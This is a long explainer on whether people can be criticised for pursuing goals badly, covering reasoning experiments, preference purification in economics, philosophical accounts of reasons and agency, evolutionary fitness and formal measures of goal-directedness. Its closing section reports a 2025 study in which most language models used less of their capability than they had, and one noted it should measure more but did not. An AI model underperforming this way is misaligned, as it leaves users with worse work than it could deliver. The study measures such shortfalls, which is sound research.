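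Oaksford and Chater deny making this inference. In their commentary, they say they justify probability theory by arguments about consistency, much like the money pump, and not by how people behave. They use behaviour to work out people's goals and how people understand their situation. Once those are settled, the best method is a matter of fact, like the shortest route round a set of towns.

This is a good reply, though it makes the selection task a worse test of whether people are irrational. Before we could say that a participant chose the wrong cards, we would have to find out what she thought she was testing. The cards she chose are only weak evidence of that, though we could also ask her.

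### Could psychologists stop marking the answers?

Elqayam and Evans recommend that researchers report and explain what people do. They would keep judgements of good and bad thinking for applied work, such as treating problem gamblers, who can benefit from learning some probability theory. Their model is linguistics, where researchers record that some speakers say "I don't know nothing" without marking it wrong.

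Girotto replies that some answers are wrong by any standard. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read a list of 19 men's names and 20 women's names, and judged that it contained more men. That judgment is wrong under any theory of counting. The arbitration problem therefore isn't universal, but it remains for tasks that have rival standards.

Foss (2011) raises a deeper objection in *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?*. He argues that reasoning is a competence, and that competence is a normative idea. Everything in the brain is metabolism, and we call some of it intelligent only because it benefits the organism by solving a problem. If so, psychologists can't identify their subject without a view about what counts as doing well. Spurrett's commentary makes a similar point with two clocks, one fast and one accurate. Someone who described only their physics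 would find that both obey the same laws, but would miss that one tells the wrong time.

Elqayam and Evans use "competence" as linguists do, as the opposite of performance, not of incompetence. A double negative can be part of a speaker's competence even if her teacher objects to it. This answers an objection about the word, but not the one about clocks. A psychologist can record that someone turned over the A and the 3 without judging her. But to describe this as an attempt to test a rule, the psychologist needs some idea of what a successful test would be.

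That idea could come from the participant. Proust points out in a commentary that people evaluate their own reasoning and try to correct what they see as errors. You don't have to try to remember a woman's name, but once you are trying, only her actual name counts as correct. A psychologist who reports that someone said "Mary", then frowned and said "No, Martha", has recorded a mistake without imposing a standard.

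Elqayam and Evans also accept that we can ask whether people achieve their own goals. They expect people to "achieve most of their goals, most of the time", which is nearly the opposite of Anna Salamon's view, though like her they don't count how often people succeed. They call problem gambling irrational, but only on the assumption that rationality means making money. A woman who takes £20 to the races for an exciting afternoon, and loses it, may still have got the afternoon she wanted. Even if we give up logic as the standard, we still have to find out what she wanted.

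### Better off by whose judgement?

Economists need an answer to that question when they advise governments. They have traditionally assumed that people choose what is best for them, but this assumption is hard to apply when people's choices vary for no good reason. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money, so the difference is hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

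In *Nudge* (2008), their book about influencing choices without restricting them, the lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler propose that policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Because people's judgements vary with how options are presented, they mean judged by the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Economists who take this approach try to reconstruct those choices and treat departures from them as mistakes. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this *preference purification*.

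Calling a choice a mistake makes it easier to justify steering someone away from it. A parent who takes chocolate from a two-year-old may be acting in the child's interests, but the child isn't mistaken about liking chocolate. An economist who claims to be correcting an adult's mistake sounds more like a helpful friend than like that parent.

It is sometimes reasonable to call a departure from a standard a mistake. In some energy markets, suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest one for them. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers would prefer to pay less for the same amount of energy, so it is fair to call their choice a mistake.

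Sunstein and Thaler's main example is harder. In their cafeteria, customers tend to choose whatever the director displays most prominently. Suppose Joe takes cream cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front. The director wants to know which arrangement would make Joe better off by his own judgment.

Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he shares Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whatever is at the front of the display. If his reasoning shows that the fruit is better, his self-control will let him take it. But suppose health and enjoyment are so different that even a perfect reasoner can't say which matters more here. He might then go with his inclination. His choices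 would depend on the display, just as Joe's do, and it isn't obvious what error he would be making.

Insisting that a rational person must rank everything wouldn't help the director. SuperReasoner could comply by picking a ranking arbitrarily and sticking to it, but the director wanted to know what Joe prefers and would instead learn a ranking that an imaginary person had made up.

Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification treats each of us as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists then try to work out what the inner agent wants. Equating this agent with the slow system of reasoning doesn't help, because that system probably evolved later to assist the fast one, and it may not be able to make every decision on its own.

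Hausman had defended purification in 2012. He sees a preference as a judgement about which option is better, taking everything relevant into account, so the position of the cake shouldn't affect it. But he also allows that sound reasoning may fail to rank some options, which is all the SuperReasoner argument requires. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a comment on Infante and colleagues, he replied that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner rational agent. That is plausible for the energy customer, since we need to know only that she wanted the cheapest tariff and misread the prices, but Joe hasn't misread anything.

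Lukas Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing to *structural rationality*, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together. We can then ask what Joe would prefer if his preferences were coherent, without supposing that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside him. But although coherence requires Joe to stop switching between cake and fruit, he could do that by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit, so the director still doesn't know which to put at the front.

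The economists Bernheim and Rangel take a more cautious approach. They discard choices people made when something impaired their ability to notice or process information, or to carry out their intentions. If the remaining choices between two options always favor the same one, they count it as better. Otherwise they leave the pair unranked. Johanna Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that the criticism of latent preferences and inner agents doesn't defeat this framework. It seems the most honest treatment of Joe, since it leaves his options unranked when his choices don't show what he really wants. But someone has to decide what counts as an impairment. If they count a prominent display of cake as an impairment but not a prominent display of fruit, they will conclude that Joe prefers fruit.

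### Savage corrects himself

The statistician Leonard Savage once reported making a mistake in a pair of choices between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais had devised. We can describe each gamble by the prize it gives for each ticket that might be drawn from a hundred.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
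| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. These preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. When he set the prizes out by ticket, he saw that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference to either choice, since both gambles in each choice gave the same prize for them. On the first eleven tickets, Gamble 1 gave the same prizes as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 the same as Gamble 4. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, found that he wouldn't, and concluded that he should have preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He said he had "corrected an error".

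Some economists would explain his first answers by distorted probabilities. People who choose as he did behave as if the difference between a 99% chance and certainty were bigger than the difference between 10% and 11%. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker developed a way to correct for this. In one of their examples, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. But as Infante and colleagues point out, people facing Allais's gambles know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them. If asked how likely a 1% outcome was, they would say 1%, so they may choose *as if* they had a false belief without having one.

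The best reason for calling a choice a mistake is often that the person held a false belief, as the energy customer did. This reason applies only if the person would have chosen differently knowing the truth. Even then, the choice may have been sensible given what the person believed, as were the choices of people who misunderstood the game with the magic carpets.

Savage's better reason for calling his choice an error was that he came to reject it himself. But someone else might look at the same table, feel surer about Gamble 4, and decide that Gamble 1 was the error. A third person might keep both answers, reasoning that ticket 1 would spoil a certain fortune in the first choice but only a slim chance of one in the second. Because the theory was his own, Savage also had a special reason to want his choices to fit it.

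Second thoughts aren't always better than first ones. In experiments Thompson describes, people gave a quick answer to a reasoning problem, said how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. People who felt strongly that their first answer was right were less likely to change it, but that feeling didn't reliably predict whether their final answer was correct. In several of the studies, people who changed their answers were often as likely to abandon a correct answer as an incorrect one.

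People are easier to trust when they disown a slip straight away. The man who takes his usual exit on a Saturday and ends up at his office can turn round without consulting his values, because he meant to go somewhere else. But people may disown a choice simply because their mood has changed. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they were asked in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch. A man who orders a Mars bar at five o'clock might regret it after lunch the next day and switch to an apple, then regret the apple by five. If each regret shows a mistake, he is mistaken whichever snack he orders.

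The comedian may be making a mistake of any of these kinds. If he believes that watching *Garfield* is good training, he is wrong, and someone could tell him so. If he sets off for the open-mic night but turns the television on out of habit, he will probably get annoyed with himself and leave. He may also know that the cartoon keeps him from working on his comedy and watch it anyway. If we asked him to think it over, he might agree that he should have gone out. He might be more likely to agree just after a friend's first paid set than halfway through a good episode.

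## Can a standard bind an agent that never accepted it?

If the comedian agrees on reflection that he should have gone out, his critic can rely on a standard he now accepts. If he disagrees, the critic needs some other ground for holding him to that standard. Philosophers have looked for that ground in what a person already cares about, in what it takes to have a goal or to act at all, and in the kind of creature a person is.

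### Walking across a chessboard

Suppose a woman crosses a town square paved like a chessboard. She walks diagonally for three tiles, then goes straight ahead to avoid a puddle. By the rules for a bishop, her first move is legal and her second is illegal, but she hasn't made a mistake, because she isn't playing chess.

We can describe how far any behaviour meets a standard, whether or not the standard applies to it. Criticising someone by a standard means saying that they got something wrong, which requires the further claim that the standard applies to what they were doing. For example, we could describe the woman's walk as a poor tango or a very slow mile, but neither description shows that she got something wrong.

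If someone sits down to play chess and moves her bishop straight ahead, her opponent can object. Even then, according to Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), the rules bind her only if she has a good enough reason to play.

Never having accepted a standard isn't always a defence. If the woman deliberately scuffed out a child's chalk drawing on her way across, we would call her unkind, and she couldn't excuse herself by saying she had never agreed to be kind. The dispute is whether complaints about how people pursue their goals are more like the complaint about the drawing or the one about the bishop.

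### Owen Wingrave's family

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) uses the story to argue that people have reasons to do only what connects with something they already care about. Applied to Owen, the argument goes roughly like this:

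1. If there is a reason for Owen to join the army, he must be able to join for that reason.
2. To do so he would have to become motivated to join, and he would have to get there by deliberating correctly. Being swept along by a rousing speech wouldn't count.
3. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has.
4. Nothing he cares about would lead him to the army, however well he deliberated.
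5. So there is no reason for him to join.

For Williams, the things a person cares about include loyalties, values, emotional reactions and projects as well as desires, and none of these need be selfish. He also thinks people can be wrong about their own reasons. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. People can also have reasons they don't know about, if some fact they are unaware of bears closely enough on what they want.

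On this view, a standard can bind someone who has never accepted it if they could reach it by deliberating well from what they care about. The comedian may have a reason to go to the open-mic night even if he has never thought of going. The view fits most of Anna Salamon's examples, in which people could get more of what they want by another method. It doesn't support a critic who thinks the comedian should care more about success than he does.

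The limits of deliberation are vague, though. For Williams, it includes finding a more convenient method, fitting several aims into the available time, working out what would make for an entertaining evening, and imagining a result so vividly that one stops wanting it. He accepts that there is no sharp boundary between reasoning and conversion. A critic can therefore nearly always hope that deliberation would change the comedian's mind. Williams describes a similar hope about a man who persuasively denies any interest in his health. If we still tell him he has a reason to take his medicine, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well.

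Williams accepts that critics can be right to call someone inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent. But he considers it "bluff" to call someone irrational while admitting that nothing the person cares about supports the critics' advice. Calling someone "bad at pursuing goals" seems closer to calling them irrational than to calling them cruel, so if Williams is right, the criticism has to connect with the person's own concerns.

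Followers of Kant would dispute the third premise, because Kant thought that reason by itself could motivate people. If he was right, Owen's present motives don't limit what he has reason to do. His family would still have to show that he has reason to join the army.

### Willing the end

Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, thinks that one standard comes with having goals at all. Her argument in *How We Can Be Free* (2024) develops a remark of Kant's:

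1. To will an end is to set yourself to bring it about, which is more than wanting it.
2. To set yourself to bring something about is to set yourself to take the means to it.
3. So anyone who wills an end is committed to taking the means.

If a woman has made health her goal, and exercise is necessary for it, she is committed to exercising. Nobody else has to impose this on her. If she would merely like to be healthy, she has no such commitment. She may decide that health isn't worth the unpleasantness of exercising, but then it is no longer her goal.

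If willing an end simply included willing the means, nobody who willed an end could fail to will the means, and telling people that they ought to would be pointless. Korsgaard replies that taking the means is part of what willing is, but that people can try to will something and fail. Similarly, someone adding up a restaurant bill can get the wrong total and still have been adding. The correct total is their standard whether or not they have ever thought about it, because otherwise they would just be writing down numbers.

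Philosophers call the requirement to take the means to one's ends the *instrumental principle*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person violates it if she intends an end, believes she must intend a certain means now to achieve it, and doesn't intend that means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska, and could fly or sail, can refuse to fly without violating the principle. A new doctoral student doesn't violate it by not yet intending to submit the final paperwork, if she trusts herself to do it when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz observes that opportunities for violating the principle may be very rare.

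The comedian probably doesn't violate the principle in this strict form. He thinks cartoons are good training, so he doesn't believe open-mic nights are necessary. Even if he did, he could intend to start going in the autumn. The two-finger typist doesn't violate it either, because two fingers are enough to get her emails written. Salamon complains that people overlook much better methods, but the strict principle doesn't require anyone to look for them. Some philosophers prefer a broader version that covers desires as well as intentions, and helpful means as well as necessary ones. More of Salamon's examples would violate that version, but it would be harder to show that everyone with a goal is already committed to it.

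### Giving up the marathon

Suppose Omar intends to run a marathon in the spring and believes he will manage it only if he decides now to start training. He keeps the intention and the belief but doesn't decide to train. He can put this right either by deciding to train or by giving up the marathon.

Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, distinguishes two ways of stating the requirement on people like Omar:

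- **Wide:** Everyone ought to make sure that, if they have an end, they take the necessary means.
- **Narrow:** If someone has an end, they ought to take the necessary means.

The wide version applies to everybody, and they can satisfy it by taking the means or by giving up the end, while the narrow version applies only to people who have the end. Schroeder argues that Kant held the narrow version, although many modern interpreters attribute the wide one to him.

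| What Omar does | Wide version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to train | He complies | He complies |
| Gives up the marathon | He complies | It no longer applies to him |
| Keeps the goal but doesn't decide to train | He violates it | He violates it |

So Omar doesn't violate the principle by dropping his goal, whichever version is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* reports an objection that giving up an end seems more like escaping the requirement than complying with it, which favours the narrow version. But the narrow version has an unpleasant consequence if we take its "ought" at face value. A tyrant who intends to stay in power, and believes that he can do so only by deciding to kill his rival, ought to decide to kill him. The wide version lets him give up power instead. (Omar could also end the conflict by persuading himself that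 he doesn't need to train, but that seems a less rational way out.)

If Omar drops his goal in March, he was still inconsistent in February. Dropping it may also be wrong for some other reason, for example because he promised a friend that they would run together. A man who abandoned every goal as soon as it became difficult could obey the instrumental principle all his life and achieve almost nothing.

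In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that people can be required to take the means to their ends only if there are also some ends they are required to have. Omar's case suggests why someone might agree. If he may drop the marathon whenever he doesn't feel like training, he could treat each missed run as a change of mind, and it is hard to see how the goal could constrain him. To hold him to it, a critic would need to show that he had a reason to keep the goal. If Korsgaard is right, we can't judge how well people pursue goals while staying completely neutral about which goals they should have.

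One could reply that dropping a goal is different from neglecting it. If Omar still tells people he is running in April and feels uneasy whenever he sees his running shoes, he probably hasn't dropped it. This could be true even if an observer would find it hard to tell.

Clearly violating the principle may not give someone a reason to take the means. Suppose a man intends to kill his boss, believes he will succeed only if he decides to poison the office coffee, and never decides to. His attitudes conflict, but resolving the conflict by poisoning the coffee would be much worse. Some philosophers, including Raz, therefore regard the principle only as a standard for how well someone's reasoning is working, much like a standard for good eyesight. Someone can fall short of it without having had any reason to meet it on that occasion. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that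 people who notice such a conflict in themselves feel some pressure to change their minds about something. The man should feel that pressure too, and should give up his intention to kill.

### Could you decline to be an agent?

*Constitutivists* hope to show that there are standards nobody can avoid. On their view, as Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, explains it, people become committed to certain norms simply by acting. Velleman, in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues that reasons for action depend on there being an aim that all action shares. He takes this aim to be self-understanding, which means, roughly, that whatever else people are doing, they are also trying to do something that makes sense to them. The argument has four steps:

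1. Behaviour counts as action only if the agent aims at self-understanding.
2. Anyone with an aim can do better or worse at achieving it.
3. Nobody can opt out of acting.
4. So everyone is subject to this standard, whether or not they accept it.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, attacks the third step. Chess players have to try to win (or at least draw), but nobody has to play chess. Enoch imagines someone who takes the same attitude to action and says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent." A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to make behaviour count as action. If a constitutivist tells him that he isn't acting, he can reply that he doesn't care. The standards of agency can't bind him unless he has a reason to be an agent, and they can't supply that reason.

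Ferrero answers that agency, unlike chess, covers nearly everything people do and includes any attempt to question it. Anyone who plays a game, does a job or decides to quit either one is acting. A chess player can step outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but someone who asks whether to be an agent is already asking for reasons and weighing them, as agents do. A creature that didn't care about reasons wouldn't ask. If it happened to produce the shmagent's speech, it would be like a parrot reciting it. People can stop being agents for a while by falling asleep, but someone who decides to take a nap is acting at least until she falls asleep.

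Enoch also considers a shmagent who can't leave but takes part half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero replies that this makes sense for chess but not for agency. Someone forced at gunpoint to move the pieces may only be pretending to play chess. But pretending is itself an intentional act, so she would already have to be an agent in order to pretend to be one.

This seems a good answer to a shmagent who wants an argument. But Ferrero admits that it disarms such a sceptic rather than refuting him. An activity's standards also don't obviously have authority over us just because we can't stop doing it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where that authority comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give people reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents.

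Even if the constitutivists win this argument, Velleman's standard wouldn't require much of the comedian, and it wouldn't require him to become funnier. If he knows that he watches *Garfield* because he likes it, his evening makes perfect sense to him. He might do worse by the standard if he calls it training but half suspects that it isn't. Ferrero notes that critics have made a similar complaint about constitutivism in general, that the bare features of agency are too thin to yield substantial norms, but he doesn't try to answer it.

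### Visiting a friend

People can act without pursuing a goal, as when they take a walk or spend time with a friend. But in *What's in an Aim?*, Singh says that constitutivists such as Velleman and Katsafanas tend to treat the aim of action as a goal. If a woman visits a friend in hospital out of fondness, it would be strange to say that she is also pursuing self-understanding. Velleman could reply that she needn't be aware of this aim, and Ferrero reports that in his earlier work Velleman placed it below the level of the whole person. But then it is even less clear why she should care how well she achieves it.

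The instrumental principle applies to part of what someone does when she visits a friend. If she intends to visit, and the bus is the only way to get there, she has to intend to catch it. The principle also applies to a walk with no destination. As Korsgaard says, what people will is an action and not just an end, and even an aimless walker may need to find her shoes. But the visitor could catch the bus every week and then spend each visit looking at her phone, which would make her a poor friend even though she had taken the means to every visit.

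Williams's account handles her case better, because he holds that loyalties can give people reasons. Her loyalty to her friend can give her a reason to put the phone away, even if she isn't trying to bring anything about. People whose aims aren't goals can therefore fail by their own standards, but someone who measured only how well they pursued goals would miss those failures.

### A wolf that won't hunt

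The philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot base standards for an agent on the kind of living thing it is. In *Life and Action* (2008), Thompson discusses sentences such as "the domestic cat has four legs". This describes the species' form of life, so it is true even though some cats have three. It also lets us say that a three-legged cat is missing something, and the cat doesn't have to accept this standard for it to apply.

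Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) applies this idea to people. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that shares the food but won't join the hunt. People need to rely on one another's promises, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks them without good reason, whatever that person wants. One could try to extend the argument to goals. People need to plan ahead, if only to have food in the winter, so there is something wrong with a person who can't.

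That is plausible for basic planning, but it doesn't extend to Salamon's list of strategic habits. If she is right that people "mostly just do things", a naturalist might conclude that this is how humans live and judge the comedian a healthy member of the species. Foot could answer that the standard depends on what people need to live well, which may differ from what they usually do. But then we have to decide what living well would be for this man, which his critics and defenders already disagree about.

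A defect isn't always a fault. Nobody blames a cat for having three legs. Foot reserves moral criticism for the will, and so for what people choose to do. This seems right, but it means we can't criticise the comedian just by pointing to his species. We also have to know what he was trying to do and what he could have known.

Foot doesn't derive a duty to reproduce from biology. She counts being unable to have children as a defect in a human being, but she doesn't think this shows that choosing not to have them is bad, because people may have good reasons for it, such as the demands of their work.

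### Are people failing at evolution's goal?

People who discuss evolution sometimes apply a harsher standard. They reason that natural selection favours genes that spread, so perhaps the purpose of humans is to spread their genes, and people who use contraception are failing at it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) that organisms carry out adaptations rather than try to spread their genes. Adaptations are traits that became common because they helped earlier generations reproduce. People like sugar and fat because ancestors who liked them tended to leave more descendants. People today choose these foods without calculating how many descendants they will have as a result, and they still like them when food is plentiful and eating more does them harm.

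Natural selection depends on how well genes do relative to rival genes. Low birth rates, or how few men hurry to donate sperm, therefore don't show that people are failing, and a population of more than eight billion doesn't show that they are succeeding. If everybody had twice as many children, and the children survived equally well, the population would grow but no gene would gain on any other. A low birth rate across a whole population needn't favour one gene over another either.

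We also can't score individuals just by counting their children. Biologists often use *inclusive fitness*, which adds credit for helping relatives reproduce, in proportion to how closely they are related. A child shares half of a parent's genes through descent, and a niece shares a quarter on average. So a childless woman whose help lets her sister raise two extra children scores the same as if she had raised one child of her own (2 × ¼ = ½).

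Suppose, though, that someone does score badly. To call this a failure at a *goal*, we need to know what the word means here. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates three ways in which biologists use it:

- **For processes with a regular endpoint.** A tadpole develops into a frog, and the body keeps its temperature steady.
- **For what an animal wants.** Scrub jays hide food where other birds can't see it, and some researchers explain this by the jays' beliefs and desires.
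- **For what a trait evolved to do.** Biologists may say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring reared instead.

The bee doesn't literally want this. Okasha says that "goal" in such explanations refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function, not to what causes the bee to act. Talk of wanting is a useful metaphor. People use the same metaphor when they say that humans have the goal of spreading their genes. Anyone who accuses humans of failing at that goal has to treat it as something humans want.

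An animal's goal can differ from the function of its behaviour, even when both are fairly clear. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright said that their goal was to keep the light around them constant, and Okasha thinks that the function is probably to avoid predators. Plankton that followed an artificial lamp towards a hungry fish would achieve the goal but fail to avoid a predator. A couple who use contraception and enjoy their sex life also get what they want, although sex evolved because it led to offspring.

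It can even be unclear whose fitness to use. Okasha describes ants infected by the liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening, an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The climb is very bad for the ant's fitness and very good for the fluke's. We can explain the climb without blaming the ant for it or praising the ant for helping the fluke.

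Fitness isn't an assigned goal either, because nobody assigned it. As Okasha notes, Darwinism leaves no room for the idea that evolution aims at anything. Owen Wingrave disappointed some relatives who wanted him to be a soldier. People who don't have children may disappoint their parents in the same way, but they can't disappoint evolution. Even if someone had created people for a purpose, that wouldn't be enough to bind them to it. If a couple have a son so that he can take over their farm, and he becomes a nurse, he hasn't failed at farming.

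People deserve neither credit for scoring high by evolution's standard nor blame for scoring low. A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm to treat his patients may do extremely well by that standard. Nobody should admire him for it, and saying that he was only doing what humans evolved to do would not excuse him.

Having children can be a person's own goal. If a couple want a family but put it off until it is too late, they may have pursued that goal badly, and they might well agree. But the standard would then be their wish for a family, which is different from a wish to spread their genes. Another couple might adopt two unrelated children and get exactly the family they wanted without adding to their fitness.

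## How do formal measures of goal-directedness choose the goal?

Anyone who faults a person for falling short of a goal has to show that the goal applies to them. Some computer scientists have taken on the smaller task of calculating how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed at a given goal, whoever chose it. Their formulas work for mice and people as well as software, but an evaluator must first supply a goal or a list of goals to search.

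Researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of goal-directedness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to help define goals and beliefs precisely. In the meantime, it suggests measuring an AI system's *time horizon*, the hardest level of task at which the system succeeds about half the time. This shows how much the system can do, but on tasks that someone else set.

### A mouse and some cheese

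The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of treating a system the *intentional stance*. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision to study, what the agent knows when making it, and a utility function the agent might be maximising.
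2. Consider every level of success the agent could have, from the worst possible average utility to the best. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of someone who predicts by guessing at random.

Entropy measures randomness. Using the most random policy at each level of performance assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. Because every level is covered, a clumsy agent can still count as having a goal.

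For a single decision with *n* options, the score is

max over *q* of E[ln *q*(*a* | *s*)] − ln(1/*n*),

where *s* is what the agent knows, *a* is what it does, *q* is one of the policies from the second step, and E is an average over the agent's actual behaviour.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policy that predicts this mouse best also heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is

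0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the highest score possible with two options.

The score measures the evidence for the cheese hypothesis over the hypothesis that the mouse moves at random. A typical move by the 80% mouse multiplies the odds in favour of the cheese hypothesis by e^0.19, or about 1.2. After ten moves, the evidence would typically favour it by about seven to one.

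A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that its results are just as unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. That change seems essential for judging people. Without it, a man who said he wanted to be a comedian but avoided every opportunity to perform would get the highest possible score.

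An agent can also succeed and still get a low score. A mouse that is equally happy with or without cheese gets the same utility from every policy, so it scores 0 whatever it does, even though it always gets what it wants. An easy goal also gives a low score, even to an agent that achieves it every time. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a grid from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more policies could do well in the larger area, which made success weaker evidence of trying.

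When the evaluator doesn't know the goal, a computer can search a set of utility functions and report the highest score. In the same grid, these scores stayed between about 32 and 35 however large the goal area was. Under the best policy, the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one the policy was designed for could explain its behavior. Similarly, a man who wants any café and always uses the closest one would seem to want that café in particular.

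The search also has to exclude some utility functions. If it includes those that depend directly on the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, as Shah's twitching robot would. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model by the text it writes would tell us little. They recommend looking at effects on the world instead, but the evaluator has to choose which effects to include, and an agent pursuing something the evaluator didn't think to measure may get a misleadingly low score.

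### Dinner or the gym

Suppose Clare's friend Dev is free on half of all evenings, and she always knows in advance which ones. Each evening she goes either to a restaurant, where Dev joins her if he is free, or to the gym. She has dinner with Dev whenever he is free and goes to the gym otherwise.

An evaluator might first score her against the goal "go to the gym". This goal gives her no reason to treat one evening differently from another, so under each policy from the second step, she goes with the same probability every evening. She actually goes half the time, so the policy that best predicts her behavior sets that probability at one half. This is no better than random guessing, so her score is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0.

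Now suppose the goal is "see Dev if possible, otherwise exercise", with a utility of 2 for dinner with Dev, 1 for the gym, and 0 for eating alone. Clare follows the only policy that gets the highest average utility. That policy predicts her perfectly, so she scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum.

Clare therefore has either no goal-directedness or as much as the measure allows, depending on which goal the evaluator enters. Both calculations are correct.

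Her score for the gym also depends on how often Dev is free. If he were free on seven evenings out of ten and she kept to the same rule, she would go to the gym only three times in ten. The best prediction would then give 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.61, and her score would rise to 0.08. She would look slightly goal-directed about the gym because she would seem to be avoiding it.

### Doing as well as one can

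A low score for the mouse could mean that it doesn't much want cheese, or that it has a poor sense of direction. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance).

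An agent that fully uses its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Suppose two models have to build a tall tower from two blocks, and picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The first model is good at measuring and could average 18 cm, but it averages only 17. It scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. The second is worse at measuring and averages 16.5 cm, which is the best it could do. It scores 1, although its towers are lower.

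Clare's evenings show how the two measures differ. The second column of scores assumes she can get to either place every evening.

| Goal the evaluator enters | Prediction score (maximum 0.69) | Capability score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the gym | 0 | 0 |
| See Dev | 0.35 | 1 |
| See Dev if possible, otherwise exercise | 0.69 | 1 |

The measures give different results for the goal "see Dev". Clare never misses a chance to see him, so she gets full marks for using her abilities. But this goal doesn't explain why she spends the other evenings at the gym instead of eating alone, so it predicts only half of what she does.

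### Towers of blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. Each model received three, four or five simulated blocks, between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to complete four tasks:

- Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower possible from two of them.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
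- Work out such a division and build it, despite distracting text and actions that sometimes go wrong.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Measurements were noisy, but the models could take an unlimited number of them. To estimate a model's capability, the researchers tested it separately on each part of the task, such as measuring one block or listing the possible towers. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

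Most models fell short of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with scores near enough to 1 that the shortfall could have been due to chance. The clearest sign of slacking was that every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but did not.

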